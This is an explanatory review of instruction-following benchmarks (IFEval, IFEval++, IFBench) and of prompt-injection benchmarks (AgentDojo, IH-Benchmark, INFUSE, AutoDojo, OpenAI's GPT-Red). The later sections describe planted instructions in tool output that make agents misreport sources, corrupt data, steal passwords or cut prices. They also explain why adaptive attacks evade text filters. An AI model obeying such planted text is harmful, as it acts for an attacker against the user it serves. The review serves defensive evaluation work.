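A tester can count either the prompts whose responses meet every requirement or the individual requirements met. A response that meets two of three requirements adds nothing to the per-prompt score but adds two passes to the per-requirement score (which Zhou and colleagues call "inst-level").

The tester can also apply each check strictly or loosely. Suppose a user wants an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold. The strict check fails the response because of the asterisks that mark bold text. The loose check passes the response if any of eight versions of it meets the requirement. These versions cover every combination of keeping or removing the asterisks, the first line and the last line.

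The loose check allows for a polite opening line, but it can also pass a response that breaks the instruction. If the limit is 400 words, a 410-word response with 15 words in its first line passes, because removing that line leaves 395.

| Model | Per prompt, strict | Per prompt, loose | Per requirement, strict | Per requirement, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.9% | 79.3% | 83.6% | 85.4% |
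| PaLM 2 S | 43.1% | 47.0% | 55.8% | 59.1% |

The loose check raised GPT-4's scores by only about 2 points, so stray formatting explains few of its failures.

Published IFEval results are hard to compare because researchers report different scores. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) uses the average of all four scores, which would be 81.3% for GPT-4, while *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) reports the two strict scores separately. IFEval++ uses the strict per-prompt score, the most demanding of the four.

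### What a high IFEval score leaves out

IFEval's prompts are fixed, so a score of 90% does not show whether a model would still succeed if the same requests were reworded or had a slightly different word limit. Two models with the same score could differ greatly in how consistently they handle such changes.

IFEval also doesn't check whether the response does the task. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (Zhou and Shbita, 2026) tested a program that always printed "AAA". The program scored 17.55, since "AAA" has no commas and stays under any maximum length. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, scored 19.72.

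Some of the original prompts were also faulty. Dong and colleagues found prompts that required a letter to appear at least six times when the checking program accepted only fewer than six. Other prompts banned commas but required the model to repeat a request that contained them. Dong and colleagues list 49 corrected prompts, although most of the corrections only made the wording match the check more exactly, for example by specifying that text in capital letters should be in English.

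*CIF-Bench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests instruction-following in Chinese, but it has little in common with IFEval. Its 150 tasks include translation, summarising and role-playing games. GPT-4 grades many of the answers, and a smaller model measures how closely the rest match a reference answer. The best of 28 models scored 52.9%. Most of the models did worse on the half of the data that Li and colleagues kept private, which suggests that some had been trained on the public half.

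CIF-Bench does vary the prompts, with five wordings of each task in the private half, but its score averages over those wordings. A model that succeeds with three of the five wordings on every input would get the same score as a model that succeeds with all five on 60% of the inputs and with none on the others.

M-IFEval is closer to IFEval in design, with checkable requirements specific to French, Japanese and Spanish. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) combines text with images and adds checks designed for Chinese and English.

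### Nine relatives for each prompt

Dong and colleagues built IFEval++ in December 2025 to measure how consistently models follow instructions when prompts change slightly. In a small initial experiment, they took 48 IFEval prompts that specify a number of words and varied that number from 50 to 800 in steps of ten. Small changes caused Qwen3-8B to fail many of the requests, even when the limit only rose from "at most 600" to "at most 610" words. This is odd because any response that met the old limit would also have met the new one.

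The full IFEval++ benchmark keeps all 541 IFEval prompts and adds nine related "cousin prompts" for each, written by a language model. Three rephrase the request, three add a compatible extra requirement, and three change the requirement or the task. The table shows one of each type for a request about sleep.

| Version | Request | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A blog post on how to sleep well, at least 400 words long | At least 400 words |
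| Rephrased | A blog-style article on the best strategies for sleeping well, with the same minimum | At least 400 words |
| Extra requirement | The original request, plus plain text with a blank line between paragraphs | At least 400 words |
| Changed requirement | The same blog post, but around 450 words long | Around 450 words |

A 900-word article would pass the first three checks and fail the last. The last version changes which responses are correct, as CheckList's directional tests do, so a model can't pass by ignoring the change. When a requirement has no number to adjust, such as a request for JSON, the related prompt keeps the requirement and changes the task.

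The program never checks the extra requirement. A model that writes 500 words but omits the blank lines still passes, so these related prompts only test whether an extra requirement makes the model fail the original one.

Some of the related prompts are harder than the originals. When Dong and colleagues had the language model change a requirement or task, they told it that the new version should typically be more challenging. The tested model may therefore fail one of these prompts because the request is harder, rather than because the model is inconsistent. Rephrased prompts are a cleaner test because the task and requirements stay the same.

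### How the validity checker works

A relative is useful only if a correct response can pass the check. GPT-5-mini therefore reviews each relative alongside the code of the program that will score it. It accepts the relative only if:

- the prompt clearly states every requirement that the program checks
- a response in the requested format can pass the program
- nothing else in the prompt contradicts those requirements

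Dong and colleagues tested this checker on 3,000 prompts containing deliberate errors, and it caught 2,997. Accidental errors may be harder to spot than deliberate ones.

Even a low error rate would matter, because a single impossible related prompt makes a model fail the whole group of ten. If 1% of the related prompts were impossible and spread at random, about 8.6% of the groups would contain at least one. Dong and colleagues argue that GPT-5's high score shows most of the test cases are valid. GPT-5 passed all ten prompts in 78.4% of the groups, so every prompt in those groups must be possible, but the other groups may still contain impossible ones.

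### The reliable@k formula

For a group of k related prompts, let passed(yⱼ) be 1 if the model's response to prompt j meets all the checked requirements, and 0 otherwise. The group's score is:

reliable@k = 1 if Σ passed(yⱼ) = k, and 0 otherwise

The benchmark score is the average over all 541 groups. When k is 1, only the original prompt counts, so reliable@1 is ordinary IFEval accuracy.

Reliable@10 can distinguish between models with the same average pass rate. Suppose two models each pass 80% of prompts. One passes every prompt in 80% of the groups and none in the others, so its reliable@10 is 80%. The other fails two prompts in every group, so its reliable@10 is zero.

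As with the spread, testing more versions can make the result worse but never better. In a separate test that used only rephrased prompts, scores kept falling until groups had about 16 prompts. Qwen3-8B and GPT-4.1-mini looked similar in small groups, but GPT-4.1-mini was clearly steadier in large ones.

### Results for 46 models

Dong and colleagues tested 20 proprietary and 26 open models. These are some of the results:

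| Model | Original prompts | reliable@10 | Difference (points) | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 78.4% | 17.5 | 18.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1% | 71.0% | 21.1 | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 58.8% | 28.8 | 32.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 84.3% | 61.6% | 22.7 | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0% | 34.8% | 38.2 | 52.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 61.6% | 27.9% | 33.7 | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 22.2% | 35.8 | 61.8% |

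GPT-5 had the highest reliable@10, but it failed at least one prompt in more than a fifth of the groups. Qwen3-0.6B had the largest relative drop, although Qwen2.5-7B lost more percentage points.

Zhou and Shbita cite 61.8% as the amount by which rewording the prompts can lower IFEval scores. This is misleading because the figure compares success on one prompt with success on all ten versions in a group. A model with the same accuracy on every version would also show a large fall if it failed different versions in different groups.

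The rankings changed too. Among the open models, Gemma-3-27B was 17th on the original prompts but 7th on reliable@10, ahead of Qwen3-8B and several other models with higher accuracy. The proprietary model with the second-highest accuracy was 0.3 points behind GPT-5 on the original prompts but about 6 points behind on reliable@10.

Larger models were generally more consistent, but training mattered too. Llama-3.3-70B scored 71.0% on reliable@10, while Llama-3.1-70B, an earlier model of the same size, scored 57.1%. Llama-3.3-70B also beat all the open reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering.

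### Where the failures fall

If GPT-5 had an independent 95.9% chance of passing each prompt, it would pass all ten in a group about 66% of the time (0.959¹⁰ ≈ 0.658). It did so 78.4% of the time. This suggests that its failures cluster in certain groups, leaving more groups with no failures.

The calculation assumes that the related prompts are as hard as the originals. If they are harder, as Dong and colleagues intended some of them to be, the expected figure would be below 66% and the evidence for clustering would be stronger. The evidence would be weaker only if the related prompts were easier. Without clustering, GPT-5 would need to pass about 97.6% of the prompts to reach 78.4% on reliable@10.

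The clustering is far from complete. In 17.5% of the groups, GPT-5 passed the original prompt but failed at least one variant. If it had failed the same groups under every version, its reliable@10 would have stayed at 95.9%.

Some types of requirement caused many more failures than others. The table shows averages for six strong models, including GPT-5 and Llama-3.3-70B.

| Requirement | Share of all ten versions passed | reliable@10 |
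|---|---|---|
| Title in double angle brackets | 99.1% | 96.0% |
| Number of words | 89.7% | 63.3% |
| JSON format | 92.5% | 56.8% |
| English text in capital letters only | 79.7% | 38.7% |

Dong and colleagues suggest that instructions about capital letters and word counts are difficult because models process text as tokens, which don't correspond neatly to letters or words. GPT-5 still handled word counts well, with a reliable@10 of 88.0%, while Qwen3-32B managed only 40.0%. The JSON result is more worrying in practice, because software that expects JSON may stop working when it receives something else. But that result is based on only 17 groups, so each group accounts for about 6 points of a model's score.

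Failures also cluster within a single type of instruction. GPT-5 passed 80.4% of the prompts that required capital letters. If its failures were independent, it would have passed all ten prompts in about 11% of the groups, but it did so in 44.0%. The difficulty of the related prompts doesn't affect this comparison, because the 80.4% already includes them.

Dong and colleagues always took each model's most likely next token, so randomness in the output doesn't explain the main results. Even with random sampling, Llama-3.3-70B passed ten runs of the same prompt 85.6% of the time, well above its 71.0% on ten related prompts.

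### Which changes do the most damage

Dong and colleagues also calculated reliable@4 for each type of change, using the original prompt and its three relatives of that type.

| Model | Rephrased | Extra requirement | Changed requirement or task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.4% | 86.5% | 88.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 88.9% | 80.0% | 80.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 77.8% | 73.4% | 70.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 48.4% | 41.0% | 37.8% |

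Rephrasing did the least damage to all four. Extra requirements hurt GPT-5 most, even though the program still checked only the original requirements. This is likely because the model has more to plan and keep track of, so it sometimes misses an original requirement while meeting the new one. Some of the extra requirements may also have made the original ones harder to meet, despite the checker's review.

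Changing the requirement or task hurt performance more for Gemma-3-27B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. These altered prompts make a new request and are also harder, so it isn't clear how much of the drop comes from each.

### Attempts to make models steadier

One possible remedy is to predict which prompts a model will fail and reword them in advance. Dong and colleagues tested three predictors on Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, measuring how often each scored a successful prompt above a failed one (chance is 50%). The models' stated confidence achieved 55% and 52%, and the familiarity of the prompt's wording to the model did no better. A simple classifier using the models' internal activity reached 76% on both, which is still too inaccurate to rely on.

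Training Qwen2.5-7B on new prompts related to those in IFEval, with correct answers from Llama-3.3-70B, raised its reliable@10 from 34.8% to more than 45%, while training on a general set of instructions slightly lowered it. But the related prompts came from the same 541 originals as the test, and Dong and colleagues removed only exact matches. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model would be more reliable on unrelated requests.

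Giving reasoning models more time to think usually helped, especially GPT-5-mini, but it made Qwen3-32B worse. Telling a model in its system prompt that it was highly skilled at following instructions did not help.

The most effective remedy was to sample several answers to each prompt and reject those that failed the check. A group then counts as a success if each of its ten prompts gets at least one passing answer. With three answers per prompt, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B both scored higher than Llama-3.3-70B did with one. The gains levelled off at about 12 answers.

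This works so well because each extra answer gives the model another chance to pass. If every answer had an independent 85% chance of passing, a model with one answer per prompt would pass all ten prompts about 20% of the time. With three answers per prompt, at least one would pass 99.7% of the time (1 − 0.15³), and the model would pass all ten about 97% of the time. Real gains are smaller because a model that fails a prompt once is more likely to fail it again.

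The method also requires a way to pick out the passing answer. In the experiment, the benchmark's checks could do this. In a real product, a language model could identify the requirements in a user's message, and a program could test each answer against them. This is practical for a word limit but not for a request to sound sympathetic. Mistakes in identifying the requirements would also reduce the benefit.

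### Requirements that models have not seen before

IFEval++ varies the numbers and wording but keeps IFEval's 25 types of requirement. Developers have trained models on these types for years, and Zhou and Shbita note that one public training dataset follows IFEval's structure. A model could therefore perform consistently on IFEval++ without being good at following unfamiliar types of requirement.

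In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) tested this with IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new types of requirement. One is to write two statements for every question, and another is to make every Nth word French. The prompts add these requirements to requests from real conversations with chatbots. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, scored below 50%, although models with as few as 2 billion parameters were scoring above 80% on IFEval.

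Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's requirements, meaning that they learned to follow those particular types of requirement rather than instructions in general. The gap between IFEval and IFBench scores does not prove this alone, because the team deliberately included challenging requirements in IFBench. For example, keeping a ratio of statements to questions is harder than avoiding commas, even without practice at either.

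Their training experiments are better evidence. In one, they trained a model on some values of a requirement and tested it on others, such as training on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and testing on limits of 1 to 20. This model consistently did worse than one trained on the tested range. Training on a wider range that included the tested values worked about as well or better. Models can therefore learn a requirement too narrowly even when its type stays the same, which may partly explain why the changed requirements in IFEval++ cause failures.

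Some of the skill transfers to new types of requirement. Pyatkin and colleagues trained a version of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning in which a program rewards the model for meeting requirements. Its score rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench, although none of IFBench's requirements were in the training data. *VerIF* (2025) reports gains on most of IFEval's types after training on only five broad kinds of requirement.

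Like IFEval, IFBench uses fixed prompts, so it tests whether models can follow new kinds of requirements but not whether they perform consistently when a request changes slightly. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) addresses another gap by testing instructions that go against the habits models learn in training.

Training on checkable requirements can also make answers worse. One prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and required at least 972 words and certain keywords. A model trained by Pyatkin and colleagues kept repeating the keywords in bold instead of solving the problem. After training, the Tülu model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

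To correct this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a second reward for answering the request well. The AlpacaEval 2 score recovered to 31.6, and the model still scored 86.1% on IFEval. They describe the decline in instruction-following as slight, but the IFBench score was only 30%, so most of the improvement on unfamiliar requirements had disappeared.

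## AgentDojo and IH-Benchmark: deciding which instructions to obey

IFEval's requirements all come from the user, so the model never has to decide whether to obey them, but an agent often does. The airline's agent takes instructions from the company that set it up and from the customer, and it may find more in the web pages, emails and files it reads. Some of these instructions will conflict.

The instruction hierarchy is a rule for settling such conflicts. The company's system instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank text returned by tools. If the airline forbids refunds on its cheapest tickets and a customer demands one, the agent should refuse. The agent should cancel a flight when the customer asks, even if a web page contains an instruction to upgrade it instead. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-BENCHMARK*, credit Wallace and colleagues with formalising the hierarchy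 in 2024.

Text from a tool has no authority of its own. The agent shouldn't carry out a new request from a web page, even if it could still finish the customer's task. However, a higher-ranked party can give a tool authority. McCauley and colleagues give the example of a system that requires an assistant to obey a permission checker. If the checker denies permission, the assistant should stop. A document merely labeled as containing an official decision has no such authority.

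Prompt injection, such as the planted sentence in the airline example, involves three of the four kinds of robustness, because an adversary chooses the text, a tool delivers it, and the model obeys the wrong party. Defences differ in which of these they address. Some filter the text before the model reads it, some restrict what the agent may do with its tools, and others train or tell the model to rank its instructions correctly.

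Refusing is often the right response to a jailbreak, but in a prompt injection the user did not write the malicious instruction and still needs their task done, such as cancelling a flight. A benchmark therefore has to measure whether the model completes the user's task as well as whether it resists the attack.

### AgentDojo's three scores

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, tests whether an agent follows an attacker's instructions while using simulated services for office work, messaging, banking and travel. The agent works by calling tools, and its calls change the state of the simulated accounts. Each test pairs a user task, such as paying a bill saved in a file, with an injected task, a different action that the attacker wants. The attacker's text is placed in data the agent will read while doing the user's task. Separate checks determine whether the agent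 completed the user's task and whether it completed the attacker's.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, define the three scores as follows:

- Benign utility is the share of runs without an attack in which the agent completes the user's task.
- Utility under attack is the share of attacked runs in which it completes the user's task.
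- The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which it completes the injected task.

Suppose a customer asks the airline's agent to check the refund terms and then cancel Friday's flight. In the clean run, the web page contains only the refund terms. In the attacked run, someone has added a line asking any assistant that reads the page to put "buy bananas" in the customer's calendar. The request is harmless, but the customer never made it. The attacked run can end in four ways:

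| What the agent does | Completes the user's task | Completes the injected task |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels the flight and leaves the calendar alone | Yes | No |
| Cancels the flight and adds the bananas | Yes | Yes |
| Adds the bananas but never cancels the flight | No | Yes |
| Stops work and warns the customer about the page | No | No |

The clean run counts only towards benign utility. It shows whether the agent could cancel the flight at all, which is needed to interpret the last two rows.

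Suppose that 100 attacked runs end in these four ways 60, 20, 5 and 15 times. Utility under attack is then 80% and the attack success rate is 25%. The agent completes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's in only 60% of the runs, but the two scores alone narrow this share only to between 55% and 75%. It would be useful to publish this share as well.

### Two tracks in IH-Benchmark

AgentDojo tests whether a model puts the user's request above text from a tool. IH-Benchmark also tests whether it puts the system's instructions above the user's, as it should. McCauley and colleagues ran each of the benchmark's 2,688 scenarios five times on 32 model configurations.

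The system-against-user track has 499 conflict scenarios, in which the system sets a rule, such as a ban on the word "example", and the user makes a request that would break it. Some requests are direct, such as asking the model to say the word. Others are indirect, such as asking for "a couple of examples", so the model has to detect the conflict itself. Models obeyed the system in 85.8% of direct cases and 83.1% of indirect ones.

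The user-against-tool track has 1,824 conflict scenarios, in which the user asks for something ordinary, such as a summary of recent emails, and a tool returns text containing an unrelated instruction. The model either receives a ready-made tool result or acts as a coding, retail or health-support agent that chooses which tools to call. The agents called the tool containing the planted instruction in 98.3% of runs, so very few runs could have passed just because the agent never saw the instruction.

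The other 365 scenarios are controls without a conflict. Some keep the system's rule but pair it with a compatible request, and others keep the user's task but remove the planted instruction. On average, models passed 96.6% of the controls on the first track and 98.3% on the second. This is good evidence that most failures in the conflict scenarios came from the conflict rather than from tasks that were too hard.

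Programs check the wording of responses and the tool calls, and an LLM judge helps to score 1,103 of the scenarios. On 300 responses that people had labelled, the judge's pass or fail decisions matched theirs every time. These are some of the results:

| Model | System against user | User against tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
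| GLM 5 | 86.3% | 71.9% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 77.7% | 32.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.6 were almost equal on the first track but 39 points apart on the second. McCauley and colleagues conclude that a model that follows its system's rules may still follow instructions from a tool. That is clearly true of Grok. But the correlation between the two tracks was 0.83 across the 32 configurations, so the first score predicts the second fairly well. It would help a company rule out the weakest models, but not choose among the better ones.

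The 15-point gap between the averages also reflects differences in what the two tracks test, not only the source of the instruction. The first track includes rules about permitted topics, which models followed especially well, while the second includes attempts to derail the user's task. On the five categories of requirement that appear in both tracks, the averages are 82.7% and 70.2%, a gap of 12.5 points. The individual tests within those categories also differ.

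Open-weight models averaged 78.6% on the first track and 55.5% on the second, a much larger drop than for closed models, which averaged 88.7% and 79.3%.

### Which planted instructions models follow

Models resisted some planted instructions much more often than others. When text from a tool told a health-support agent to close other people's support tickets, models resisted 94.0% of the time on average. They resisted only 45.9% of the time when it told them to reply in a different language, and 45.4% when it told them to misreport what the source said. GLM 5 protected private information in 90.8% of the relevant scenarios but kept to the required format in only 38.0%.

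A model that ranked instructions only by their source would treat all of these alike, because a web page has no authority to choose the language of a reply or to close a ticket. The pattern suggests that many models also respond to how harmful an instruction looks. McCauley and colleagues tried to separate the effects of source and apparent harm by using mostly requests that are harmless in themselves, but they acknowledge that some of the actions may overlap with behaviour that developers train models to avoid.

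The weakness matters because an attacker may not need the agent to do anything forbidden. For example, when a customer asks for a summary of a contract, a sentence planted in it could make the agent misstate the cancellation fee. The customer may then lose money even though the agent sent no data and called no unauthorised tool.

On the system-against-user track, the hardest rule was a ban on all tools, which models obeyed 53.2% of the time. They obeyed a ban on one particular tool 89.5% of the time, possibly because they still had other ways to help, while a total ban often meant refusing the user's request.

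A detailed warning in the system prompt about text from tools raised the average share of planted instructions that models resisted from 63.4% to 76.2%, but some models improved much more than others. With no warning, Grok 4.20 resisted 31.0% and Nova 2 Lite 31.6%. With a detailed warning, Grok resisted 88.9%, but Nova only 35.2%. Grok's average of 61.2% combines results with and without a warning, so a company that used it with a good warning could expect far better results.

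The effect of stricter wording on the other track is harder to interpret. Telling models to ignore attempts to override a rule raised their average from 78.3% to 93.2%. Adding a scripted refusal then lowered it to 85.0%, but models also had to give that refusal to pass, so the drop could come from models that kept the rule and refused in their own words.

McCauley and colleagues presented each planted instruction in four ways, and average resistance ranged from 64.0% to 75.4% across the four. Grok did best on the presentation that was hardest for models overall. An attacker who learns which presentation works on a particular model will do better than these averages suggest.

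A model can usually pass a user-against-tool scenario without finishing the user's task, since the main requirement is not to follow the planted instruction. An LLM judge examined 10,000 passing responses to measure how often this happened, and rated 79.0% as fully completing the user's task and 16.8% as substantially completing it. Fewer than 1% made no attempt, so most models weren't passing by refusing the task.

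### INFUSE: longer jobs at the command line

Most of IH-Benchmark's scenarios are short. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 40 longer jobs, such as fixing a program or setting up a server, which they do by typing commands into an isolated computer. In its 56 attacks, the planted text appears in places the agent has reason to look, such as files, settings and program output. The attackers' goals include stealing passwords and corrupting data.

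Across 19 models with no added defence, an LLM judge found that the planted text had compromised 19.6% of attacked runs on average. A run counted as compromised only if the text influenced what the agent did, not if the agent simply noticed or quoted it. Programs that looked for concrete evidence, such as an altered file, found it in 15.4% of runs. No model refused outright in more than 1.0% of runs.

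The true rate may be higher than 19.6%, because Nguyen and colleagues found that the judge, GPT-4o-mini, tended to miss compromised runs. Its agreement with the consensus of human reviewers was 0.53, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for a panel of three models.

| Model | Compromised, by judge | Compromised, by program | User's task completed, no attack | User's task completed, under attack |
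|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.8% | 7.5% | 17.5% | 19.3% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 8.4% | 5.6% | 65.0% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% | 92.5% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% | 92.5% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 8.6% | 75.0% | 52.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 11.4% | 62.5% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41.9% | 36.2% | 92.5% | 69.3% |

Nguyen and colleagues warn that Claude Sonnet 4.6 may not be the safest model in the study, even though the judge's compromise rate of 3.2% makes it appear so. A spending limit cut many of its runs short, leaving less time for it to be misled. The programs also found evidence of compromise in 11.4% of its runs, more than three times the judge's figure.

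Newer and larger models were not consistently safer. GPT-5 was compromised more often than both the small GPT-5-Nano and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, though GPT-3.5 Turbo completed so few tasks of any kind that its lower rate is weak evidence of resistance. The larger Llama and Gemma models did better than the smaller ones, but Qwen2.5-32B was compromised more often than Qwen2.5-14B (25.7% against 20.9%). Scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, correlated only weakly with the rate of compromise (−0.28).

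GPT-5's results are the most worrying for an ordinary user. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, and the judge found 26.3% of runs compromised, so it must have done what both the user and the attacker wanted in at least 20.6% of runs, more than three quarters of the compromised ones. Nguyen and colleagues report that GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as a necessary part of the job. The user would get finished work with no obvious sign that GPT-5 had also followed the attacker's instructions.

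The rates also depend on the software that connects a model to the computer. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 attacks that had succeeded in their own simple setup and repeated them in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. Only 102 (22.4%) succeeded again. Some of this drop may be due to chance, because they selected attacks that had worked in a single run, and a few of those would probably have failed on a second try in the original setup.

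### Fixed attacks and attacks that adapt

The attacks in AgentDojo, IH-Benchmark and INFUSE are mostly static, like those in AdvGLUE. By contrast, He and colleagues study adaptive attackers, who watch how the deployed agent behaves and keep rewriting the injection. Real attackers can often do the same by trying the product.

He and colleagues compared static and adaptive attacks on AgentDojo with seven defences, using the most successful attack of each type against each defence. On a small Qwen model, the average success rate was 21.7% with static attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. On a small Llama model, it was 11.5 points higher with adaptive attacks.

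This comparison probably exaggerates the effect. He and colleagues measured the static rates on 420 cases, but the adaptive rates on only 40, because adaptive attacks are expensive to run. They chose those 40 from cases where the model was vulnerable, so the success rate might have been higher on them even without adaptation. Static results on the same 40 cases would show how much of the rise came from the attacker's revisions.

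Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, provide a cleaner comparison, since they ran both kinds of attack on the same groups of AgentDojo tasks. In AutoDojo, a language model writes an injection, learns only how often it succeeded, and tries again for up to six rounds. It has no access to the agent's internal workings and does not know which defence is in use. These are the attack success rates against an agent running on GPT-4o-mini:

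| Defence | What it does | Static attack | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filters text from tools | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Filters text from tools | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Filters text from tools | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Restricts the agent's actions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard blocked the static attack completely but let through more than a quarter of the adapted attacks. The static results alone would rank it first of the four, but it was third against AutoDojo.

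He and colleagues explain why filters are so easy to get around. A filter asks whether a piece of text looks like an injection, and an attacker can change how the text looks without changing what it asks for. It is harder to get around a defence that asks whether the agent's next action follows from the user's request, because the attacker does not control that request. DRIFT works partly in this way. CaMeL and ROPE, two other defences in the study, track where information came from before letting it influence an important action, and they also held up well. (Ma and some of the same colleagues designed ROPE.)

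The choice of model can also make a defence look better than it is. With no defence, the static attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time, so any defence tested on that model would appear almost perfect.

An adaptive score can also understate the worst case, because AutoDojo stops after six rounds and a patient attacker would continue. In a few cases, mostly with weak defences, AutoDojo succeeded less often than the static attack, because Ma and colleagues require its final injection to differ from the ones it started with. Running both attacks and reporting the higher success rate would give a more realistic estimate.

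### OpenAI's automated attacker

Developers have begun training models to find these attacks. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) reports that the company's latest models scored so close to the maximum on the commonly used robustness tests that the tests could no longer show whether a new model was better. OpenAI also argues that people cannot produce attacks fast enough, or in enough variety, to train against.

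GPT-Red is a model that OpenAI uses only internally. It sends an attack, observes the response and tries again. OpenAI trained it alongside a group of defending models, rewarding GPT-Red when it caused a failure and the defenders when they resisted the attack and still completed their original tasks. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks.

GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of indirect injection scenarios that were not in GPT-Red's training, compared with 13% for human testers. It also attacked an agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and to cancel another customer's order.

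OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which arrive in the chat rather than through a tool. This is an improvement, but the test favours the defender because GPT-5.6 had learned from GPT-Red's attacks, while GPT-Red had finished training before GPT-5.6 existed. R2D2 in HarmBench likewise resisted the attack its developers had trained it against, but not others. OpenAI's human and outside testers help check for this problem, and the company says it will keep using them.

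Injections that arrive through tools succeed more often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives average success rates of 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.94% for its sibling model Luna on OpenAI's indirect tests.

In October, OpenAI released new models with the same names and published their results in a system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% on tests of the instruction hierarchy and 97.13% on indirect injection, according to 鲍's news report on the card, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*. Luna scored 99.79% and 95.80%.

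GPT-6 Sol failed about once in 10,000 attempts on the first kind of test and about once in 35 on the second, indirect kind. The two kinds may differ in difficulty, but text from tools was also the harder case for most models in IH-Benchmark. If OpenAI used the same indirect tests for both generations, Sol's failure rate fell from 3.77% to 2.87% while Luna's rose from 2.94% to 4.20%.

A failure rate of 2.87% is low for a single attempt but, as with jailbreaks, an attacker can try many times. If attempts were independent, planting text on 24 web pages would give about an even chance of at least one success. Nguyen and colleagues cite a public competition in which people found successful injections against all 13 models, including some that already had defences.

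### What agents lose when they ignore instructions

An agent that ignored all instructions in files and web pages could resist every injection, but users sometimes want it to follow those instructions. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user leaves to outside content. If the user asks the agent to change an address to 1234 Maple Street, the request contains everything it needs. If the user asks it to pay the bill in a file, it has to get the amount and the payee from the file. If the user asks it to do everything on an online to-do list, the list also determines which actions it should take, so it can't do the job without following the instructions there.

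These open-ended requests were also the easiest to attack. With the static attack and no defence, GPT-4o-mini completed the injected task in 87.5% of the open-ended cases, compared with 43.3% and 63.9% for the two more precise kinds of request. The instruction hierarchy only partly solves this problem. The user has given authority to the to-do list, much as a system can give it to a permission checker, but not to a stranger who adds a line to the list. If the agent sees only a single list, it may be unable to tell which line the stranger wrote.

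Defences that work outside the model reduce the share of tasks that agents complete when there is no attack. In AutoDojo, the filters PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced this share by between a quarter and a half because they removed harmless text that the agents needed. Restricting what agents may do can also reduce it. DRIFT lowered it from 70.2% to 45.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL gave the best protection overall but caused the largest drop on four of the five models. Progent and ROPE, which also restrict actions, lowered the share by at most 7 points, so strong protection does not always require a large drop in completed tasks.

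Adding a warning to the prompt takes fewer resources, but its effects are hard to predict. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on five models, using attacks and tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable. Explicit instructions to disregard planted text cut the average rate of compromise from 58.2% to 14.3%, while two general-purpose safety filters left it at about 44%. With the warning, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's task completion rate rose by 42.4 percentage points, presumably because the planted text no longer distracted it, but Gemma-3-12B's fell by 16.9 points.

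There is less evidence about models that developers have trained to ignore planted instructions. He and colleagues trained two small models to check whether each action fits the user's request. None of six adaptive attacks succeeded more than 10% of the time, and the average success rates were 2.92% and 3.75%. The models kept most of their usefulness with or without an attack. OpenAI says that training GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red did not affect the model's normal abilities, including its results on tests for refusing too much, but it gives no figures.

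IH-Benchmark would not reveal this kind of loss. None of its user-against-tool scenarios contains a tool instruction that the agent ought to follow, so a model that ignored every tool instruction could score 100% on them. A better test would use the same file, containing the same instruction, in two scenarios. In one, the user would ask the agent to follow the file, and in the other, only to summarise it. The correct behaviour would change with the user's request, as in CheckList's directional tests, so a model could not pass both versions by always obeying or always ignoring the file.

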